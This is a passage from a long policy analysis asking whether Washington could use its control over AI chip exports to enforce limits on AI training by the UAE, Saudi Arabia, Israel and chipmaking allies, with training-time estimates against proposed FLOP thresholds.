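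The Commerce Department rule covers only access by companies from China and other embargoed states, and does not restrict a partner's own AI training. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a message to Beijing that American chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The same legal method could be used to limit AI development. BIS now claims that an operator abroad sometimes needs American permission to put chips it already has to a new use. If officials applied that requirement to training a model above 10^24 FLOP, rather than to serving a Chinese company, they would have the outline of a development limit covering nearly every advanced AI chip in the world, possibly without new legislation. They would still have to learn of a forbidden run in time to act. If a friendly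 government told its operators to proceed anyway, BIS would again have to rely on threatening to block future chip shipments.

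## How has Washington treated the Gulf's AI buildout?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to host some of the world's largest data centres, and they need American-designed chips to fill them. Since 2023 Washington has used that need to get Gulf companies to drop Chinese suppliers, submit to security checks and invest in the United States. Washington has not asked either government, in any published agreement, to limit the AI models it trains.

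### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

In October 2023 BIS widened the chip controls it had written for China. Because of the risk of diversion to China, exporters also needed a licence from 17 November to send the most advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1 and D:4. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, a list BIS keeps because of concerns about missile technology.

G42 had more to lose than any other Gulf company. It is an Abu Dhabi technology group under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used equipment from China's Huawei, and American officials feared that technology sold to G42 would leak to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department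 to consider export restrictions on G42, which denied any link to the Chinese military. In April 2024, after talks involving the American and Emirati governments, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove the Chinese equipment.

Washington had changed the behaviour of a friendly state's leading AI company without blacklisting it. But G42 had commercial reasons to comply, since it was replacing Chinese suppliers with American ones that had better chips. Microsoft gained a partner, and in May 2024 the two announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya that included a data centre. Under a limit on training, G42 would have had to buy less from American companies, so its compliance over Huawei is weak evidence of how either side would react to such a limit.

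That November, Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley described the American dilemma in the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*. Officials wanted to protect the technology, but if they were too protective, Gulf governments might buy from America's adversaries instead.

### The campus agreements of May 2025

Under President Biden, the UAE's ties to China limited its access to chips, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president met in Abu Dhabi and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help run it.

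The Commerce Department outlined the terms in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed to work with Washington on checking who used the computing power. KSL reported that, according to the White House, the UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the agreement as a step towards "U.S. AI dominance".

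The Commerce Department did not say how many chips. Under draft terms described in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the arrangement might run to 2030. Over the life of the arrangement, G42 alone might have received the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, or 20 to 30 times the ordinary national allowance under the Diffusion Rule.

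Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the finished campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other project announced by then (The National (2025)). A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so this would be equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s. A single developer using the whole campus at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 hours and MIRI's 10^24 threshold in about seven minutes.

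Saudi Arabia's agreements that month were smaller. Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*.

### The first approvals

The chips took much longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. In November 2025, six months after the Abu Dhabi ceremony, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor them, but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list the requirements. The stated purpose was again American dominance in AI.

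Hancock (2026) notes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later that day, Washington approved about 6 per cent of that number. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced chips to the UAE only in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

BIS was therefore controlling the flow quite tightly, but the amount it approved was large relative to a limit on AI development. At 16-bit precision, 35,000 of these chips provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^26 in a little over five weeks.

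### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4, and out of D:3, which covers chemical and biological risks, and into A:5, a group made up mostly of treaty allies. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS named the buyers in the UAE that could now receive AI chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces.
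- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other buyers, including most state-owned companies and government contractors, still needed a licence. BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. To keep their approval after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply again. BIS set no maximum number of chips for anyone on the list.

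In exchange, the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI spending with investment in American data centres. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran that began in February. In the Federal Register notice, BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed in the UAE.

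Emirati officials put more weight on their record of compliance. Minister of State Saeed Al Hajeri said the decision recognized the country's export controls (Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*), and Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). But the war seems to have mattered a great deal. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House once the fighting began. They pointed to India, which had won better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

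American technology companies could also expect revenue, Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove questioned financial ties between Trump and Tahnoon and said the decision could be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the UAE's help against Iran did not show that it could keep a data centre secure.

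BIS expected the change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, across all kinds of goods, and save $950 in paperwork. The applications were worth more than that to Washington because each one gave BIS a chance to ask what the buyer wanted the goods for, attach a condition or refuse.

### Pakistan's wartime bargain and the UAE's

Washington made a similar exchange with Pakistan after 1981, when it needed a route to supply the Afghan resistance. In both cases the United States was involved in a war near a partner's borders and relaxed a technology policy to keep that partner's help. Neither partner had to give up the programme it cared about.

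The UAE, however, had broken no rule. Pakistan needed a waiver because it was building an enrichment plant that American law penalised, whereas BIS could present the Emirati upgrade as a reward for good behaviour as well as for help in the war. The UAE's case is therefore weaker evidence of leniency than Pakistan's, because it shows Washington being generous to a useful partner rather than ignoring a violation.

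In other ways, Washington was more lenient with the UAE than with Pakistan. It gave Pakistan aid and fighter jets but never centrifuges, while the UAE's reward was the hardware that an AI limit would restrict. Reagan told Zia to keep enrichment below 5 per cent, but no American official publicly set a limit on the UAE's AI training. Congress also put an end date on Pakistan's waiver and had to keep extending it. G42's approval has an end date too, but the Emirati government's approval does not.

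The difference in what Washington supplied would matter most after the war. Pakistan felt the loss of its aid and undelivered F-16s at once, but the UAE would keep its installed chips even if Washington lost interest in it after a settlement with Iran.

### Stricter treatment for Singapore and Malaysia

Four months after easing the rules for the UAE, BIS tightened them for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. By early December 2026, the basic position for the most advanced chips was as follows.

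| Country | Its own government | Its leading AI companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence | No licence for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | No licence for eight named companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence; Humain has approvals | Licence |
| Qatar | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Licence | Licence | No licence if the seller reports the sale |

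The Emirati armed forces can therefore buy chips without the licence that a Singaporean ministry would ordinarily need. BIS explained the new controls by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026)). The Megaspeed affair made that risk believable for Singapore. But the UAE is also a trading hub, and in the July notice BIS acknowledged that smuggling networks might try to exploit its ports and airports. In September 2025, BIS added two entities in the UAE and one in Singapore to its blacklist (BIS, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025)). Those listings did not specifically concern AI chips and are too few to rank the two countries by risk, but they make it hard to treat the UAE as obviously the safer destination.

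The UAE had accepted more supervision than Singapore and Malaysia, which may justify part of the difference in treatment. It had a technology agreement with Washington, and BIS had approved its buyers by name, which is easier to police than approving sales to a whole country. Singapore and Malaysia might earn similar treatment by agreeing to similar terms.

The rest looks political. The Commerce Department was trying to show it was tough on China after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). In 2026, Singapore had nothing to offer that was as urgent as help against Iran. It first responded by saying it was reviewing the rule (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)).

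Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not get the UAE's upgrade. Both are in group D:4, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the written licence requirement for that group. Buyers in Qatar still need licences even though Trump signed an order in the autumn of 2025 pledging to treat an attack on the country as a threat to American security.

Saudi Arabia continues to expand under licence. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting by the end of the year. Fifty megawatts of that capacity is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

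### No ceiling on training

Over these three years, Washington asked Gulf governments and companies about Chinese suppliers, Chinese customers, physical security, investment and, in G42's case, nationality. It never publicly asked for a limit on the size of the models they trained. The Commerce Department has not published its licence conditions in full, so they could include such a limit. That seems unlikely, because officials have publicized the other safeguards and would have had little reason to hide this one.

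The omission matters in practice because the UAE trains its own models. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using chips rented from Amazon. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times MIRI's proposed limit. No American rule forbade the run, and Washington raised no public objection.

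The 2025 and 2026 agreements made larger training runs easier. A government agency in Abu Dhabi can now buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it and train any model it wants, as long as it follows the separate rules on weapons uses and Chinese customers.

### Could Washington still use its hold over Gulf chips?

One view is that Washington is gaining influence it can use later. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear security standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. A Gulf state that chooses American technology needs American approval for each new generation of chips, and its operators are used to reporting to BIS. A later administration could add a training limit to the requirements those operators already follow.

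Gulf governments seem to feel this dependence. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, their more immediate concern was that Washington might approve exports more slowly, Hancock reports. Members of Congress were already using Nvidia's turmoil to push several chip-control bills. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to checks on how buyers use its chips.

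The opposing view is that Washington has too much to lose by using this influence. The UAE is paying for data centres in the United States, and American companies have planned much of their Gulf business around the campus. Refusing chips would put both at risk, along with Emirati help against Iran. Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments. That protects the deals from a change of management at Nvidia, but it also means a president who cut off chip supplies would be going back on an American commitment.

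The record since 2023 favours those who doubt that Washington would enforce limits on its partners. Washington got G42 to cut ties with Huawei when G42 had few advanced chips and badly wanted more. Since then it has approved much larger quantities of chips, and its demands have mostly brought business or investment to the United States. It has not yet asked a Gulf government for anything that would cost American companies a large sale.

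Washington's leverage over the campus will also weaken as chips are installed. The UAE Embassy says the first 500 megawatts will come online in 2026. If Heim's ratio holds, that tenth of the site could support about 250,000 B200s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly five days. From then on, Washington would have to act through the American companies on the campus, or threaten something other than chips, to stop a training run there.

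Washington will have one convenient opportunity to limit training before the campus is complete. G42's licence-free access expires on 6 April 2027, and if the company has not become American by then, BIS could make a limit on training a condition of renewal. So far, the only condition BIS has published for that date concerns G42's nationality.

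## Would Washington hold Israel to conditions it has agreed to?

Israel has not agreed to limit the AI models it trains, so the best recent test of whether Washington would hold it to a promise concerns weapons. In March 2024, five months into the war in Gaza, Israel assured the United States in writing that it would use American arms lawfully and would not arbitrarily block American-backed aid. This promise had published terms, deadlines and a possible penalty, unlike Golda Meir's 1969 promise to Nixon, which historians have had to reconstruct.

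### The written assurances

President Joe Biden set the terms in National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20) on 8 February 2024, as members of Congress called for conditions on aid to Israel. Senator Chris Van Hollen had already proposed a similar amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025) points out that the memorandum was executive branch policy, not law, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

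The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Safeguards and Accountability* (2024) required the secretary of state to obtain two "credible and reliable" written assurances from any government receiving weapons paid for by Congress. The government had to promise to use the weapons in line with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. It also had to promise not to arbitrarily restrict US-delivered or US-supported humanitarian aid in any conflict where it used the weapons.

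Countries at war had 45 days to sign and the rest had 180. If a government missed its deadline, the United States would pause transfers until it signed. If the secretary of state or defence later decided that a government's assurances were in doubt, he had 45 days to report to the president and propose a remedy, ranging from "refreshing the assurances" to suspending further transfers. The first report to Congress was due within 90 days, and later ones were due every fiscal year.

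The automatic penalty therefore applied only if a government failed to sign. A government that signed and then broke its assurances would lose weapons only if an official chose to question them and the administration chose to act, much as the Symington amendment had no effect until a president made a finding. Either secretary could also waive the requirements in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The memorandum exempted air defence systems, so Washington could have suspended bomb shipments to Israel while still sending it rocket interceptors.

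Seven governments at war had to sign by late March: Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine. All of them did.

### The May 2024 finding

The report to Congress came on 10 May, two days late. A State Department spokesman told reporters that the department had never done such an exercise and was taking care to get it right, according to CBS News.

The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) says it is "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its obligations under humanitarian law or with the best practices for protecting civilians. The department had received 85 allegations of civilian harm in Gaza for review and closed about 40 per cent of them. Israel had opened criminal investigations, but American officials knew of no prosecutions for harming civilians or breaking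 the laws of war since the conflict began.

The department wrote that Israel "did not fully cooperate" with American efforts on aid, particularly in the first months. Some senior Israeli officials had encouraged protests against aid convoys. Conditions improved after Biden called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu on 4 April, three days after Israeli strikes killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. The White House said afterwards that American policy would depend on Israel's immediate action, which some analysts took as a threat to slow arms deliveries. Israel opened another crossing and let in more trucks, and more supplies entered Gaza in April than in any previous month of the war.

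The department said it did "not currently assess" that Israel was restricting American aid in a way that would trigger a legal ban on assistance. It also judged all seven governments' assurances credible and reliable enough for weapons transfers to continue.

Officials defended this mainly by saying how little they could know. They had no staff on the ground in Gaza, and judging a single strike could require information that only the attacking force had. Hamas operated among and beneath civilians, so a strike on a school or hospital might have been lawful. American intelligence agencies had no direct indication that Israel was deliberately targeting civilians, though they thought it could do more to avoid harming them. Officials also argued that a country could commit individual violations and still be committed to the law overall, if it was investigating them.

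They also gave strategic reasons, arguing that the weapons had helped Israel deter Iran and Hezbollah and that American law commits Washington to preserving Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. *Blinken's Report to Congress Highlights Israel's Robust Law of War Compliance Framework* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, stressed the detail the department had given about Israel's efforts to limit civilian deaths and investigate incidents.

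Critics objected mainly to the conclusions officials drew from the report's facts. *Murphy Statement on State Department's Report on Israel's Compliance* calls the assessments "a tough, honest look" at the war but expresses disappointment with the outcome. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* describes how former State Department officials noticed that the report avoided legal conclusions about specific strikes. Critics suspected that officials had fitted the finding to the existing policy of supplying Israel.

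The wording gives some support to that suspicion. The department called the assurances "credible and reliable so as to allow" transfers to continue, which ties its judgement of the assurances to the transfers that depended on it. This may just restate the memorandum's test in legal language. But the uncertainty officials described should have counted against the assurances at least as much as for them, since Israel was causing part of it. The department acknowledged that Israel had not shared complete information on whether American weapons were used in alleged violations. A partner has little reason to share such information if its absence counts in favour of continuing to supply them.

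An AI limit would face the same problem if the partner held the only records of what its chips had computed. The State Department's doubts about Gaza arose partly from the war, and a data centre would be much easier to inspect. But Israel controlled what American visitors saw at Dimona in peacetime too.

### The bombs Biden withheld

The Biden administration was withholding some weapons from Israel in the same week that it accepted Israel's assurances. In early May it paused a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs that Israel had requested, because it feared Israel would use them in Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza. Biden also warned on CNN that he would not supply weapons for an attack on the population centres there.

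Israel went into Rafah anyway. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later argued that the operation was more restrained than Israel had originally planned. That may be true, but he had an obvious interest in showing that American pressure had worked. The administration released the 500-pound bombs in July 2024 but held the 2,000-pound bombs until Biden left office. In August, while still holding those, it notified Congress of more than $20 billion in possible arms sales to Israel, including up to 50 new F-15 fighters. President Donald Trump released 1,800 of the larger bombs in January 2025.

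Congress mostly opposed the pause. Six days after the State Department delivered its report, the House voted 224 to 187 for a bill to stop the administration from withholding weapons. In November 2024 the Senate rejected three attempts to block arms sales to Israel, none of which got more than 19 votes. A president who wanted to enforce an AI limit against Israel would probably face opposition from both chambers.

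### The October letter

On 13 October 2024, Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, again worried about aid, wrote to their Israeli counterparts demanding "concrete measures" within 30 days, including a surge of humanitarian supplies. They warned that failure to act "may have implications for U.S. policy" under existing law. An administration spokesperson soon weakened the threat by saying the letter "was simply meant to reiterate the sense of urgency".

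The relevant law, section 620I of the Foreign Assistance Act, bars certain assistance to countries that restrict American humanitarian aid, though the president can waive it. When the 30 days ended on 12 November, the State Department said it had not concluded that Israel was violating American law, which was weaker than finding that Israel had complied. It said it would keep watching. Later in November, the Biden administration approved a possible $680 million package of small bombs and guidance kits for Israel. The Congressional Research Service found no public record that Biden ever enforced section 620I against Israel.

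The April call and the October letter suggest that a formal deadline does not ensure enforcement. The call set no deadline, but Israel knew Biden was angry about the aid workers' deaths and acted within weeks. The letter set a deadline and cited the law, yet the administration imposed no penalty when the deadline passed. The need for the letter also suggests that the improvement Biden won in April had not lasted.

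### The Leahy law

The Leahy law is narrower than NSM-20. It forbids American assistance to any foreign military or police unit if Washington has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. In principle, Washington can withhold aid from one battalion without cutting off the whole country. A barred unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

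Israel receives so much aid that American officials often cannot tell in advance which unit will get it. In such cases the State Department must give the foreign government a list of barred units, and that government must agree not to pass the aid on to them. The United States and Israel have had such an agreement since 2021. As of May 2025 there was no public record that the department had ever given Israel a list.

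The department had found that some Israeli units committed gross violations, but it let them keep receiving aid because it said Israel had addressed the abuses or was doing so. Former officials argued that the department would not have accepted the same steps from other governments. Blinken denied any double standard. In 2024 the department reportedly found credible evidence that two Israeli units had abused Palestinian detainees at Sde Teiman, a detention site in the Negev desert, but Blinken never made the formal determination that would have ended their aid. An Israeli military court convicted one reservist of abusing detainees in February 2025, and prosecutors indicted five more soldiers soon afterwards. Those cases somewhat support the argument for leaving such abuses to Israel's courts, although the conviction and indictments came after Blinken had left office.

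### The end of the memorandum

Trump's national security adviser, Michael Waltz, rescinded NSM-20 on 21 February 2025, just over a year after Biden issued it. Republicans had long said it duplicated other human rights safeguards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Repeals Biden-Era Arms Transfer Policy* (2025). Van Hollen called rescinding it a "disservice to our national security". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the memorandum had imposed "baseless and politicized conditions" on a close ally in "a war of survival".

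The Republicans were right that the Leahy law and section 620I were still in force, but both have had little visible effect on aid to Israel. The main loss was probably the yearly report, which had made officials state publicly that they thought Israel had probably misused American weapons, even if they kept supplying them.

Conditions on aid may soon matter less. The two governments have been negotiating a successor to the current aid agreement, which promises Israel $38 billion from 2019 to 2028, and Netanyahu wants to phase the aid out. In June the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026) pointed out that officials might not apply the Leahy law to weapons Israel bought entirely with its own money. Israel would still depend on American aircraft, parts and missile defence, so Washington would keep much of its leverage, but fewer laws would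 require Washington to use it.

### When the issue was China

The United States was much firmer about Israeli arms sales to China. In 2000 Israel planned to sell Beijing the Phalcon airborne radar system, and in 2004 and 2005 it planned to upgrade China's Harpy attack drones. Successive administrations and members of Congress objected to both. Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, threatened to hold up $250 million in aid over the radar, but the subcommittee voted him down 9 to 6.

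Israel has since ended its formal defence ties with China and created an agency to control its arms exports, apparently under American pressure. In a 2005 agreement, Washington promised not to block Israeli arms deals for purely commercial reasons. Israel has been less cautious about civilian business with China. In 2021 a Chinese state-owned company began running a new terminal at Haifa, where American warships dock.

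Support in Congress therefore does not make Israel immune to American pressure. Israel gave up a profitable line of exports to Washington's main rival, but that was a case of diversion control. A limit on Israel's own AI training would be more like the Gaza conditions, because American officials would be judging what Israel did for its own security.

### Israel's access to AI chips

Israel has usually had easier access to AI chips than the Gulf states. The 2023 rule that required licences for chip exports to the UAE exempted countries that also belonged to certain favoured groups, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, names the exempted countries as Israel and Cyprus.

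The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended this privilege by putting Israel in the middle tier. IntelliNews' *Biden imposes chip export controls on Israel in final days* warned of delays for Israeli companies, universities and defence systems. Biden's officials were evidently willing to propose a limit on Israel's computing power, though they never had to enforce it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin processors for data centres in Israel by 2030. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) contrasts this with Qatar's 300,000 chips, which the Commerce Department had approved a week earlier. That the Israeli sale came through a company announcement suggests that Israel still benefits from the older exemption. Washington has not publicly attached any condition on training to the sale.

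Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) estimates that the deals are worth $25 billion to $30 billion and will increase the number of AI processors in the country about twentyfold. Its estimate of the number of Blackwell and Rubin chips is lower, at a little over 150,000. Even if all of these were B200s, a Blackwell model slower than the Rubins, they would be equivalent to about 345,000 H100s, or seven times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary national quota.

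No Israeli company trains any of the most capable public models. But Israel has a large technology industry and hosts some of Nvidia's biggest operations outside the United States, according to ABC News' *Nvidia and others unveil plans for AI factory build-out in Israel* (2026). An Nvidia executive said new data centres there would give Israelis the computing power "to create and deploy intelligence at home". Nvidia also relies on Israeli engineers for networking processors, so cutting off Israel could hurt Nvidia too.

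Israel could break a strict limit before the new chips arrive. SDS, an Israeli data centre company, already has a site with 4,000 Blackwell processors. If these are B200s and run at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, they could reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take the same site about ten months, so Washington still has some time to use its control over chip supplies if the limit is that high. Israel's electricity regulator may also slow the build-out. It stopped issuing licences to data centre developers in July and had not resumed by the end of November.

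### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft restricted the Israeli military's use of computing power, which the American government had not done. On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

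On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said investigators had found evidence that "supports elements of" the *Guardian*'s reporting, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He presented the cut-off as a business decision and said that "Microsoft is not a government or a country".

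Microsoft acted on partial evidence, as the State Department could have done in 2024. Microsoft had less at stake than the department, because it kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel and did not have to worry about weakening Israel against Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups urged the company to go further.

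The cut-off may not have hurt the unit much. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data, according to Lawfare. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the *Guardian*'s report that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft's decision came seven weeks after that story. A developer with that much warning could copy a partly trained model and finish training it elsewhere, if another company would rent it enough chips.

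Microsoft's method is more encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a training limit. Investigators used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and emails, and did not look at what the ministry had stored. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information the company could not get because of its privacy commitments. This seriously limited the investigation of surveillance, because a storage bill does not show whose phone calls are in the files. A limit based on total FLOP would be easier to check than surveillance, because investigators could use the cloud company's rental records.

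However, this works only while the Israeli government rents from companies willing to act. Globes expects SDS, which builds and operates its own data centres, to receive half of the chips Nvidia has promised. If the Israeli government trained a model there, Microsoft could not stop it by closing an account.

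## Could Washington police Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, which make the chips and the machines?

Unlike Israel and the Gulf states, which buy their AI chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips, or the memory and machines needed to produce them. Washington therefore can't cut off these suppliers without hurting itself.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, along with most of the world's other advanced chips. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips mounted beside it, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. The best of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML also makes the older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light,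 and Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* names Japan's Nikon as the only other major maker.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Belfield proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their AI regulation. The threat of losing chip imports might work on Saudi Arabia or Poland, but it is hard to see how it would work on Taiwan, which makes the chips.

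American companies also have some power over TSMC and ASML, because TSMC's factories use American etching and inspection equipment and ASML's EUV machines need a light source built in San Diego. But if Washington stopped American firms from servicing TSMC's factories, Nvidia would soon run out of chips to sell. Washington would therefore need the producers' consent to limit AI chip production, or a form of pressure much milder than a cut-off.

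### Seven years of pressure over China

Washington first pressed for limits on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Leodex's *US pressures ASML over China's access to advanced chip-making tools* dates the Dutch block on sales to China to 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. The Dutch government was giving up a future market, which was easier than giving up an existing one.

Washington had to bargain harder for its next request. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking equipment to China, leaving Dutch and Japanese companies free to take the business. The three governments reached an unpublished arrangement in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls that year. The Dutch controls covered ASML's most advanced DUV machines. According to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, a commentary from IEP@BU,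 a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, American officials even brought their support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The larger EU countries gave the Dutch little help because they were more worried about what American subsidies would do to their car industries. If this account is right, Washington was willing to link a chip control to Europe's security. Habib and Lord had ruled out making such a link to South Korea's security in their 1975 memorandum.

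In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed control over many foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment containing chips that could not have been made without American technology. Almost all modern machines contain such a chip. But BIS exempted countries with matching controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, which could keep issuing their own licences as long as their rules resembled Washington's. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt, and South Korean companies also had the most to lose from new limits on selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

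Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have factories in China that need a steady supply of American equipment. In 2025 BIS withdrew their standing permission to import it, effective at the end of the year. But Washington did not shut the factories. By the following spring, Samsung and SK Hynix had one-year waivers for foreign DUV machines, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The companies can keep operating, but they have to worry about renewal every year.

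This is the closest Washington has come to restricting what an allied company makes in its own factories. It acted because those factories were in China, and it has shown no interest in limiting Samsung's output in South Korea.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to go further. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would require Washington to impose its own controls on allied chipmaking equipment if the allies did not adopt equivalent ones. The bill originally gave allies 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a text that allowed 240. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, helped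 introduce the companion bill there.

The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out a timetable:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the "chokepoint" equipment that China can't make for itself in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that most need it.
2. Diplomats ask the countries that make the equipment to stop selling it to China and to require licences for servicing machines already in the listed factories.
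3. By day 240, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not.
4. Without that certificate, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to the equipment of the countries named, and write to the companies' chief executives about the penalties.

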